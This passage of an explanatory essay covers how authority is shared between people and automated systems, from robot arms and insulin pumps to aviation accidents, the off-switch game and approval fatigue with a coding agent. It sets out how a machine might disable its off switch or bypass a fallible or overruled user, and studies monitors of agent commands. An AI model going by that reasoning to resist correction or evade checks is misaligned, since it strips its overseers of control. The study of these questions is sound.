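The distance rule goes wrong because it ignores where the user has been heading. Dragan and Srinivasa also tested a method that uses her path so far. An object is an unlikely goal if that path would be a long detour on the way to it:

*P*(goal | path) ∝ *P*(goal) × exp(−detour)

The detour is the cost of the path so far, plus the minimum cost from the current position to the goal, minus the minimum cost from the start to the goal.

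In the example, half a second of pushing right amounts to 5 cm of movement, counting only the user's commands. That is a detour of 5 + 25 − 20 = 10 cm if the user wants the bottle, and 5 + 45 − 50 = 0 cm if the user wants the cup. If both objects were equally likely at first and every 10 cm of detour divides an object's likelihood by *e*, the probability of the cup is now 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%, even though the bottle is still nearer. After a full second, it is 88%.

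These probabilities add up to 100% over the objects on the machine's list, so a high figure may only mean that the other objects fit even worse. For example, a user might reach for a napkin that isn't on the list, along a path that is a detour of 14 cm for the bottle and 30 cm for the cup. The machine would still give the bottle a probability of 83%. The method in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) deals with this by measuring how well the most likely goal explains the user's input, and gives her more control if even that goal explains it poorly.

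Confidence-based blending also gives little help while the goal is unclear, even though some movements would be useful whatever the user wants. Other roboticists treat the goal as a hidden part of the state and plan over all possible goals. The planner updates the probability of each goal with every command and chooses the movement with the best average result. An exact solution is usually too slow for a moving arm, so a common shortcut scores each movement as if the goal would become known immediately afterwards.

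Suppose the bottle and the cup are both 40 cm ahead, one 15 cm to the left and the other 15 cm to the right, and are equally likely to be the target. Moving 10 cm straight ahead brings the gripper 9.2 cm closer to both. Moving 10 cm towards the bottle brings it 10 cm closer to the bottle but only 6.9 cm closer to the cup, an average of about 8.5 cm. Moving straight ahead is the better of the two moves until the bottle's probability passes about 73%.

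Because the shortcut assumes that the uncertainty is about to disappear, it assigns no value to a movement whose only benefit is revealing which object the user wants. There is also no single *w* to cap, so a designer who wants to guarantee the user a minimum share of control has to add a separate rule.

### Faster help is not always welcome

Dragan and Srinivasa asked eight students to grasp one of two objects on a table with a robot arm that followed their body movements. Each student used timid and aggressive assistance on easy and hard tasks, with correct and incorrect predictions of the target object. To make a prediction incorrect, the researchers assigned the student the farther object while the robot predicted the nearer one.

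An average task took about 28 seconds. Incorrect predictions added 30.1 seconds compared with correct ones, and aggressive assistance added 19.4 seconds compared with timid assistance. The 19.4-second figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because the robot was wrong half the time. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, aggressive assistance was faster for every participant. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time, but that threshold is only approximate because there were eight participants.

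The students mostly preferred the faster mode. But when the task was easy and the prediction correct, some chose the slightly slower timid assistance because they felt more in control. Others followed the arm's motion and were content, but they didn't realise it had taken over because it was going where they meant to go, so they could hardly have been supervising the transfer of control.

When the robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly pushed against it. A system that treats this resistance as evidence of a mistake can give control back early. Timid assistance also made people's goals easier to predict, because they moved less precisely when the machine did most of the task. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, a later version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded that the weight should depend on the particular user as well as on the machine's confidence.

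*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight without predicting a goal. The weight depends on whether the two commands point the same way, how closely the scene resembles the robot's training data, and how hard the person pushes. By its formula, if the scene is thoroughly familiar and the person pushes at a fifth of full strength in the direction the robot is already going, the robot's share is 91%. At three-fifths of full strength, its share falls to 7%. A light push in the opposite direction reduces it to almost nothing, so the user who wanted the cup would have got control back at once. The weight changes over several steps to give the person time to react.

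Smith and colleagues wanted to train robots that would later work alone. A person corrected the robot as it worked, and the robot then learned from movements that blended the person's control with its own. On two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard and scooping almonds into a bag, it later succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than a robot trained on corrections in which the person took full control. Two of the researchers provided those corrections, and the gains were smaller with corrections from 14 novices. The novices worked faster with blending, but the researchers found no difference in how they rated the experience.

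### A wheel that both can turn

With a blended joystick, the user can't tell from the stick's position what the arm is about to do, but force feedback can let her feel it. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) describes systems in which the person and the machine both exert force on the same wheel, stick or pedal, and its position controls the vehicle. In a car, motors can act like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the system has calculated. A stiffer spring gives the system more authority.

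The blending formula reappears here in physical form. If the driver's arms also act like a spring around the angle she prefers, the wheel settles at a weighted average of the two angles, with

*w* = system's stiffness / (system's stiffness + driver's stiffness).

Suppose a driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees to the left while the system holds it straight. If both are equally stiff, the wheel settles at 5 degrees. If she tenses her arms and becomes three times as stiff as the system, it settles at 7.5. She can therefore change the weighting *w* without pressing a button, and as long as the motors are weaker than she is, she can overpower them.

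Abbink and colleagues review a 2005 experiment in which Griffiths and Gillespie gave drivers this kind of guidance. The drivers followed their lane at least 30% better and needed to look at the road about 29% less. But when they had to leave the lane to avoid objects, they worked harder and hit more objects than drivers without guidance, because the wheel was still pulling them back to the centre. A later design loosened the wheel around the angle that led into an obstacle. The driver chose which way to swerve, and the system then helped her along that path. In a simulator, this reduced crashes, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than without help.

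Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019) report in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* that strong steering guidance improves performance but drivers tend to prefer weak guidance. One remedy is to stiffen the wheel only when the driver needs help. An early version stiffened it whenever the car left the middle of its lane. This made drivers work harder, because many were happy to be slightly off-centre and had to steer against the guidance. The system in *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) adjusted its authority according to muscle activity in the driver's forearm. Both attentive and distracted drivers had a lower workload and less risk of leaving the lane than with fixed guidance or none.

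Most of this evidence comes from short sessions. Abbink and colleagues note that researchers have usually compared force feedback with manual control rather than with full automation, and have rarely studied whether people come to depend on the feedback or lose their skills.

### Insulin from two sources

Banik and Hovakimyan object that blending human and system control needs the person's input at every step, which makes it too tiring for long operations. Automated insulin delivery avoids this problem because the person and the algorithm act at different rates. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, so their blood glucose climbs if they get too little and can fall dangerously low if they get too much. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers every few minutes, while the user may act only a few times a day.

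Most commercial systems are hybrids, in which the algorithm controls the background supply and the user announces meals.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| How much background insulin to deliver now | The algorithm |
| Whether to correct a high level between meals | The user, and in some systems the algorithm too |
| How much carbohydrate to enter for a meal | The user |
| Whether to set a temporary target, for example before exercise | The user |
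| Whether to suspend the algorithm | The user |
| The settings it starts from, such as insulin per gram of carbohydrate | The user and her doctor |

The user's and the algorithm's insulin doses add up in the bloodstream rather than combining as a weighted average. The algorithm can add insulin but cannot remove any. Suppose a user needs 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and receives 1 unit an hour of background insulin. If she enters 60 grams and eats only 40, she has taken 2 units too many. The algorithm can only withhold the background insulin, which takes two hours to make up the difference. If she enters 40 grams and eats 60, it can deliver the missing 2 units, but late, once her glucose has risen.

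The International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, published in 2019, tested one hybrid system, Control-IQ, for six months. It randomly assigned 112 people to the system and 56 to a pump and sensor without the algorithm. Time in the target range (70 to 180 mg of glucose per decilitre) rose from 61% to 71% in the first group and stayed at 59% in the second. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Since both groups had a sensor and a pump, most of the difference is probably due to the algorithm.

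The benefit was larger at night (76% against 59%) than during the day (70% against 59%), as might be expected, since the user is asleep and has no meals to estimate. But *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven trials, found similar gains by day and night, with an overall improvement of 11.75 points. It found no significant reduction in low glucose during the day.

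The gain also seems to last. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 users, whose time in range rose by over 10 percentage points within two weeks and stayed there for the year. The median user had the algorithm running 94% of the time. The analysis had no control group and included only people who used the system for 12 consecutive months, so it leaves out anyone who stopped sooner.

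### Doing without meal announcements

*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that users often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them. Newer systems try to manage without that information. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial at a residential camp in which 16 adolescents spent three days under each of three conditions: entering carbohydrates in grams, announcing meals without an exact amount, and announcing nothing. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% in all three. The trial was too small to detect modest differences, and three days at a camp are quite different from a school term.

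A fully automated system also helped 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* reports that they spent 52.8% of the time in a target glucose range of 100 to 180 mg per decilitre, compared with 37.7% on their usual insulin. Each treatment lasted 20 days. Participants could not see their sensor readings during the usual treatment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect as well as the 2019 trial did. Most participants said they spent less time managing their diabetes with the automated system, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger test designed to follow 244 adults with type 2 diabetes for 26 weeks.

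Leaving out the meal announcement removes a source of error, but the algorithm can then respond only after glucose starts to rise. Injected insulin also takes time to work.

### When the sensor or the software fails

If the sensor stops sending readings, a hybrid system typically returns to the background insulin rate that the user and her doctor programmed. She then measures her glucose with a finger-prick test and decides on any further doses herself. This default works because they chose the rate beforehand and she doesn't have to react quickly. It is still less safe than parking a rover, since a fixed rate can be wrong for someone who has just been running. A fully automated system needs a fallback too, and its user may be out of practice at choosing doses.

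Wrong readings are more dangerous than missing ones because the algorithm keeps acting on them. If the sensor reads too low, the pump may withhold insulin the user needs. If it reads too high, the pump may deliver insulin she doesn't need, and nobody can remove it. She then has to notice the symptoms, check with a finger-prick test, suspend delivery and eat some sugar.

Software can fail in the same way. During the 2019 trial, the researchers found an error that could stop insulin for several hours or deliver an unwanted dose on restart. They suspended the algorithm as a precaution, and 33 participants managed their own pumps for up to four weeks until an update was ready. The error caused no serious harm. In the dialysis trial, the only severe episode of low glucose during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running. One episode proves little, but a system's safety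 record should include the hours when control has returned to the person.

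## Who has the last word when they disagree

A driver who disagrees with a steering system can push harder on the wheel, and the car follows a path between the driver's and the system's. Some disagreements can't be settled by compromise. If two aircraft are converging and one party wants the first to climb while the other wants it to descend, the average is level flight, which may cause a collision. One instruction has to prevail, and everyone involved needs to know in advance which one. Aviation offers some of the best-documented cases because investigators can often reconstruct, second by second, what each person and system did.

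### Two instructions over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane bound for Brussels were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency.

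| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
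| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight had pointed out the instruction to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Nobody in that cockpit knew the Boeing was descending too, although they could have inferred that its crew had probably received the opposite instruction.

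The controller knew even less, because TCAS sent nothing to the ground. He could learn of its instructions only from the crews, and the Boeing crew's report coincided with another call. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled a visual warning that would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

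The BFU concluded that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, and TCAS would normally have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed it. TCAS can reverse its instructions when a crew does the opposite of what it was told, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Both were descending together, so they never met that condition. TCAS therefore depended on both crews obeying it, which the rules did not clearly require.

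International procedures allowed pilots to use "their best judgement and full authority". The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave the controller the highest priority. The Boeing's operator, by contrast, based its training on clear American guidance to follow TCAS, and each crew roughly followed its own documents.

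The BFU agreed in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but noted that a pilot in this position has no better basis for that decision than TCAS. It recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller tells them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The procedures of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, now require this. The BFU also wanted TCAS to send its instructions to controllers automatically, and asked the Swiss authorities to keep at least two controllers on duty at all times.

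### A command that kept coming back

TCAS only advises pilots, but on the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS moved the tail surfaces itself. The MAX has heavier engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and its nose tends to rise in some conditions. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* explains that MCAS countered this by pushing the nose down, and that it worked only while a pilot was flying by hand. It therefore acted when the pilots had the most reason to think they alone were in control.

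On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on that single sensor and pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with the trim switches on his control column, but MCAS could push it down again about five seconds after he released them. According to AirInsight, an aviation news site, he kept countering the software at around 5,000 feet while the first officer tried to work out what was wrong. The first officer then took over the controls, and within seconds the aircraft went into its final dive. All 189 people on board died.

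The captain of the Lion Air flight had formal authority over the aircraft throughout. The crew could have cut power to the automatic trim with two switches, as another crew had done on the same aircraft the day before. But investigators found that the pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction, according to the Samoa Observer's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

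In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, an attempted override either succeeds or fails. By that standard, the captain's corrections kept succeeding, but each lasted only a few seconds. A designer therefore has to decide how long an override lasts as well as who may use it.

The Indonesian investigators found that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control" (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). They also blamed maintenance work and the crew, and Molloy counts nine contributing factors (*Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and regulators grounded the model.

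The American regulator, the FAA, let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020 with new software and new training. MCAS, the software that automatically pushes the nose down, now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots already had the authority to overrule MCAS, and these changes gave them the physical ability to do it.

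People in a conflict with automation may also stop noticing other things. In an experiment at ISAE, a French aerospace institute, such a conflict led operators to persist with what they were doing and narrowed their attention to part of the situation. Something similar may have happened in the Lion Air cockpit, where the captain kept making the same correction amid several alarms. The accident doesn't confirm the laboratory finding, but the finding is a reason not to rely on a pilot to diagnose the software while fighting it. The researchers have also looked for ways to detect this narrowing from an operator's behaviour and bodily signals.

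### Taking over at the last moment

Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 and F-35 fighters, also takes the controls, but only to stop the aircraft from hitting the ground. It compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot. The pilot doesn't need to do anything but can override the manoeuvre, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

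Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists three requirements for the system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Not interfering ranks above preventing collisions. Pilots have to fly low and in close formation, and a system that kept stepping in would be useless to them. The system avoids most of this interference by waiting until the last moment to act. A pilot who has seen the ground will normally have pulled up by then. One who hasn't pulled up is probably distracted, disoriented or unconscious, so the lack of a response is evidence that the machine should act.

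AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes how a trainee lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016 and the automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes. However, the laboratory helped to develop the system, and its count of rescues doesn't include how often the system stepped in needlessly.

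Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011) write in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* that warnings alone were no longer enough, because they depend on the pilot to act. Pilots still insisted on final authority, and the test team at first let them override the system at any time. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, extensive testing and discussions with other test pilots changed that attitude. One likely reason is that a disoriented pilot may feel certain the aircraft is climbing and override the system just when it is needed. The override is still useful because the terrain map could be wrong.

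### Why a machine would accept correction

Engineers and regulators decided who would prevail in each of these designs. Neither TCAS nor MCAS could plan ways around a pilot, but a more capable system might. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off.

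Assistance games are meant to remove that reason. In these games, the person and the machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but the machine is uncertain what that is and has to learn it from what she does. If she reaches for the off switch, that is evidence that the machine's plan was bad.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. The machine can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. If it proposes the action, she either lets it go ahead or switches the machine off, an outcome worth 0.

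Suppose the calendar assistant has to decide whether to decline an invitation for its user. Declining is worth 10 if she doesn't want to go and −20 if she does. The assistant puts the probability that she doesn't want to go at 0.6, while she always knows whether she wants to go.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Decline without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Do nothing | – | 0 |
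| Let her decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

If the person is perfectly rational, letting her decide is best because she stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action might turn out to be either good or bad. The same reasoning explains the value of an answer in the lunch example.

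### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that she doesn't want to go, but she answers wrongly 20% of the time, perhaps because she misreads the date. Declining without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the assistant asks, she approves a good refusal 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so asking is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8.

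The assistant now does slightly better to bypass her. The error rate alone doesn't explain this, because in the first example the same fallible user would still make asking worth 3.2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. What matters is how her mistakes compare with the machine's uncertainty. When acting has a positive expected value, deferring is better only if her error rate is below

(1 − *p*)*L* / [*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*],

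where *p* is the probability that the action is good, *G* is the gain if it is, and *L* is the loss if it isn't. At 90% confidence the limit is 2/11, or about 18%. At 99% it is only 2%, which few people could meet.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the point with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation would let an overconfident machine bypass a competent adult. If the assistant were 99% sure it was right when the true probability was 60%, it would calculate an expected value of 9.7 for acting and about 7.9 for asking a user who errs 20% of the time. It would therefore act, even though the true expected values were −2 for acting and 3.2 for asking. The person's correction is most valuable when the machine is overconfident, which is also when the machine has the least incentive to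 accept it.

The kind of mistake matters too. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, people err less when more is at stake. Someone who wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time but wrongly approves the bad one only 2% of the time would make asking worth about 7.9 in the second example, more than the 7 from acting alone. For a machine whose estimate of the action's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring:

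Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how much her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she reverses the machine's choice. The first term is the benefit of her judgment, which grows with the machine's uncertainty. The second is the value that would be lost if her reversals were random, like a power cut caused by lightning.

A designer could make the machine defer more by artificially raising its uncertainty (σ²), but the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Its uncertainty therefore has to be well calibrated, which is harder to check than whether it has an off switch.

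### Private knowledge, costs and wrong models

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfectly rational person may not be enough if the machine knows something she doesn't. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

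| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy for both therefore has the assistant sometimes act without her approval. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always defer to her, and she would approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

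Explaining the proposal fully is the best remedy in this example, but partial measures can backfire. Garber and colleagues prove that in some cases, giving the person more information, or the machine less, makes the machine defer less often. Limited communication between them can have the same effect.

Asking also carries no penalty in the original game, and Garber and colleagues note earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the game's main results depend on this. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) assigns separate penalties to asking and overseeing. If the machine asks and the person steps in, her correction has to outweigh both penalties. If she trusts the machine instead, the penalty for asking brings no benefit.

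Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified a further gap themselves. In their game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from her use of the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Carey's related objection that a machine can resist correction even inside an assistance game if it starts with a wrong model of the person's values or rationality. The invitation example with 99% confidence is a simple case. Carey's objection seems the most serious, because no designer can be sure that the model is right.

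Some researchers want a machine to accept correction regardless of how uncertain it is. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine separate safety goals that rank above its task, and penalises steps that permanently remove future options. A machine built this way would let the user stop it even when it was certain that she was mistaken. This protects against overconfidence, but the machine would also obey a user with poor judgment, such as a toddler.

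*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the aim to accepting shutdown in specified circumstances. This restriction is reasonable because stopping can do harm. A fighter jet that cancels its pull-up halfway hits the ground, and a partly sent batch of invitations is hard to undo. The off-switch game leaves out such harm because it assigns shutdown a value of 0.

These results are theorems about idealised agents, and most concern a single decision. There has been some progress towards practical use. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This suggests the approach can work on larger problems, but mistakes in Minecraft do little harm, so the game is only a mild test of whether a machine will accept correction.

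### Who should prevail

Zhu and colleagues, in their review of human–agent interaction, hold that people should always be able to override a machine, and some laws require a means of intervention. The main argument for this is that machines can have faults nobody foresaw. MCAS passed certification despite its faults, and a machine cannot judge whether its own confidence is justified. But people who can always override a machine will sometimes do so wrongly. Pilots' freedom to disregard TCAS contributed to the collision at Überlingen, and ICAO responded by restricting that freedom.

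Others would let machines prevail in narrow, tested emergencies, such as those that TCAS and Auto GCAS handle. Both systems act in seconds, on information the pilot often lacks, and prescribe one short manoeuvre before normal flying resumes. MCAS was also narrow, with a single function in a particular flight condition, but it relied on one sensor and could repeat its command indefinitely, and the pilots didn't know how to respond to it. Even a narrow system should therefore have priority only if the people it affects know about it and a single faulty part cannot trigger it.

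A more ambitious view is that authority should go to whoever has proved more competent. If statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, its supporters argue, people should drive far less or not at all. This view has the advantage of basing authority on evidence, but the more accurate party is not always the one who should decide. In the second invitation example, declining without asking is wrong 10% of the time. A user who is wrong 15% of the time is less accurate, yet asking her is worth 7.35, compared with 7 for acting alone, because she catches most of the serious mistakes. A fair test of competence would compare the machine alone with the machine and the person together.

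### The dispute over permanent human control

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued in public about how far this third view should extend. Citing unnamed sources, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had previously said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many other cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

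Rival leaders objected to any general transfer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

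Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

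Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Anthropic said that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. All three leaders work for companies building increasingly autonomous systems, so each has a commercial interest in how the public sees this question. Their stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest, because none defends government by AI and all automate tasks. The distinction between automating tasks and governing is less clear in practice. For example, software could decide which patients receive a scarce treatment, which is both a task and a way of governing people.

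On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he presents this as a matter of democracy as well as safety, saying that elected governments should shape AI's future. He is most worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The other three cover openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good and stays out of the wrong hands.

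Giving TCAS priority over a controller is compatible with permanent human control, because people wrote that rule, after an accident and a public investigation, and can repeal it. TCAS has the last word for a few seconds of flight, but people still decide when it should have priority. The same arrangement could work for a calendar assistant or a medical device, as long as people can still judge how well the rule is working. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". People could then still have the legal power to change such a rule but not know when they should.

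## Whether the person with the final say really decides

A person who approves a single action can also have a power without knowing when to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave economists the terms "formal authority", the right to decide, and "real authority", effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

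### Who knows the facts

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because picking another one blindly could be disastrous. If neither knows, they choose no project.

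Suppose the user of the calendar assistant is busy and has the facts she needs for one decision in ten, while the assistant has them for nine in ten.

| Who knows the facts | Probability | With *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9 | Whose preference prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | *E* | 10% | The user's |
| Only the assistant | (1 − *E*)*e* | 81% | The assistant's |
| Neither | (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 9% | Nobody's |

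The user approves every action, yet the assistant in effect makes 81% of the decisions. That may be sensible, depending on how much she values the option the assistant prefers. Let α be that value as a share of the value of her own favourite option. If her own favourite is worth 100 and α is 0.9, the arrangement is worth 10 + 0.81 × 90, or about 83. If α is 0.3, it is worth only about 34. The assistant has the same real authority in both cases, so she can't tell from the 81% alone whether she should worry.

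### Why a better assistant gets less scrutiny

The user's attention also depends on how good the assistant is. She gets the full value *B* of her favourite option if she knows the facts, but only α*eB* on average if she approves blindly. The gain from investigating is therefore (1 − α*e*)*B*, and she should investigate only as long as the benefit of a little more effort outweighs the effort itself.

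Suppose the user knows the facts with probability *E* = (1 − α*e*)/2, where *e* is the probability that the assistant knows them and α is 0.9. If the assistant knows the facts half the time, the user knows them 27.5% of the time, and the assistant in effect makes 36% of the decisions. If the assistant improves to 90%, the user knows the facts only about 10% of the time, and the assistant's share of the decisions rises to 81%. If the user had stayed as attentive as before, that share would have risen only to 65%.

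Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. Both affect people who supervise several software agents at once.

In a company, this loss of control has a benefit, because subordinates investigate more when the boss is less likely to overrule them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies the model to an organisation with an AI and an employee, where only the employee needs this encouragement. The AI identifies the organisation's best option with probability *q*. The employee can investigate too, but she prefers a somewhat different option. With the simplest cost function in the paper, her chance of learning the facts is 1 − β*q* if she has the final say and 1 − *q* if the AI has it, where β measures how well the AI's choice suits her.

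The table sets α and β to 0.9 and the value of the organisation's best option to 100.

| How often the AI finds the best option | How often the employee learns the facts, if she has the final say | Value if she has the final say | Value if the AI has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 30% | 73% | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| 50% | 55% | 72.0 | 72.5 |
| 80% | 28% | 82.8 | 83.6 |
| 95% | 15% | 94.3 | 95.2 |

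A mediocre AI leaves the organisation worse off than no AI, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI makes up for. Giving her the final say hardly helps, since with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time, it raises her chance of learning the facts only from 20% to 28%. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose choices the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

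The size of the effect depends on the generous assumption that an employee without AI always learns the facts. The basic model also assumes that the AI either has the answer or stays silent. This leaves out the case that matters most for oversight, in which the AI confidently recommends something harmful and the person has to notice.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked its user before running a command that could do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

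The 97% approval rate could reflect careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if that many were harmless. The users' settings are better evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with constant requests. In June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent run practically any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval prompts.

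To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no effect, since only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran its automated check, a language model that judges each action before it happens, on the same commands. The published totals break down as follows.

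| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

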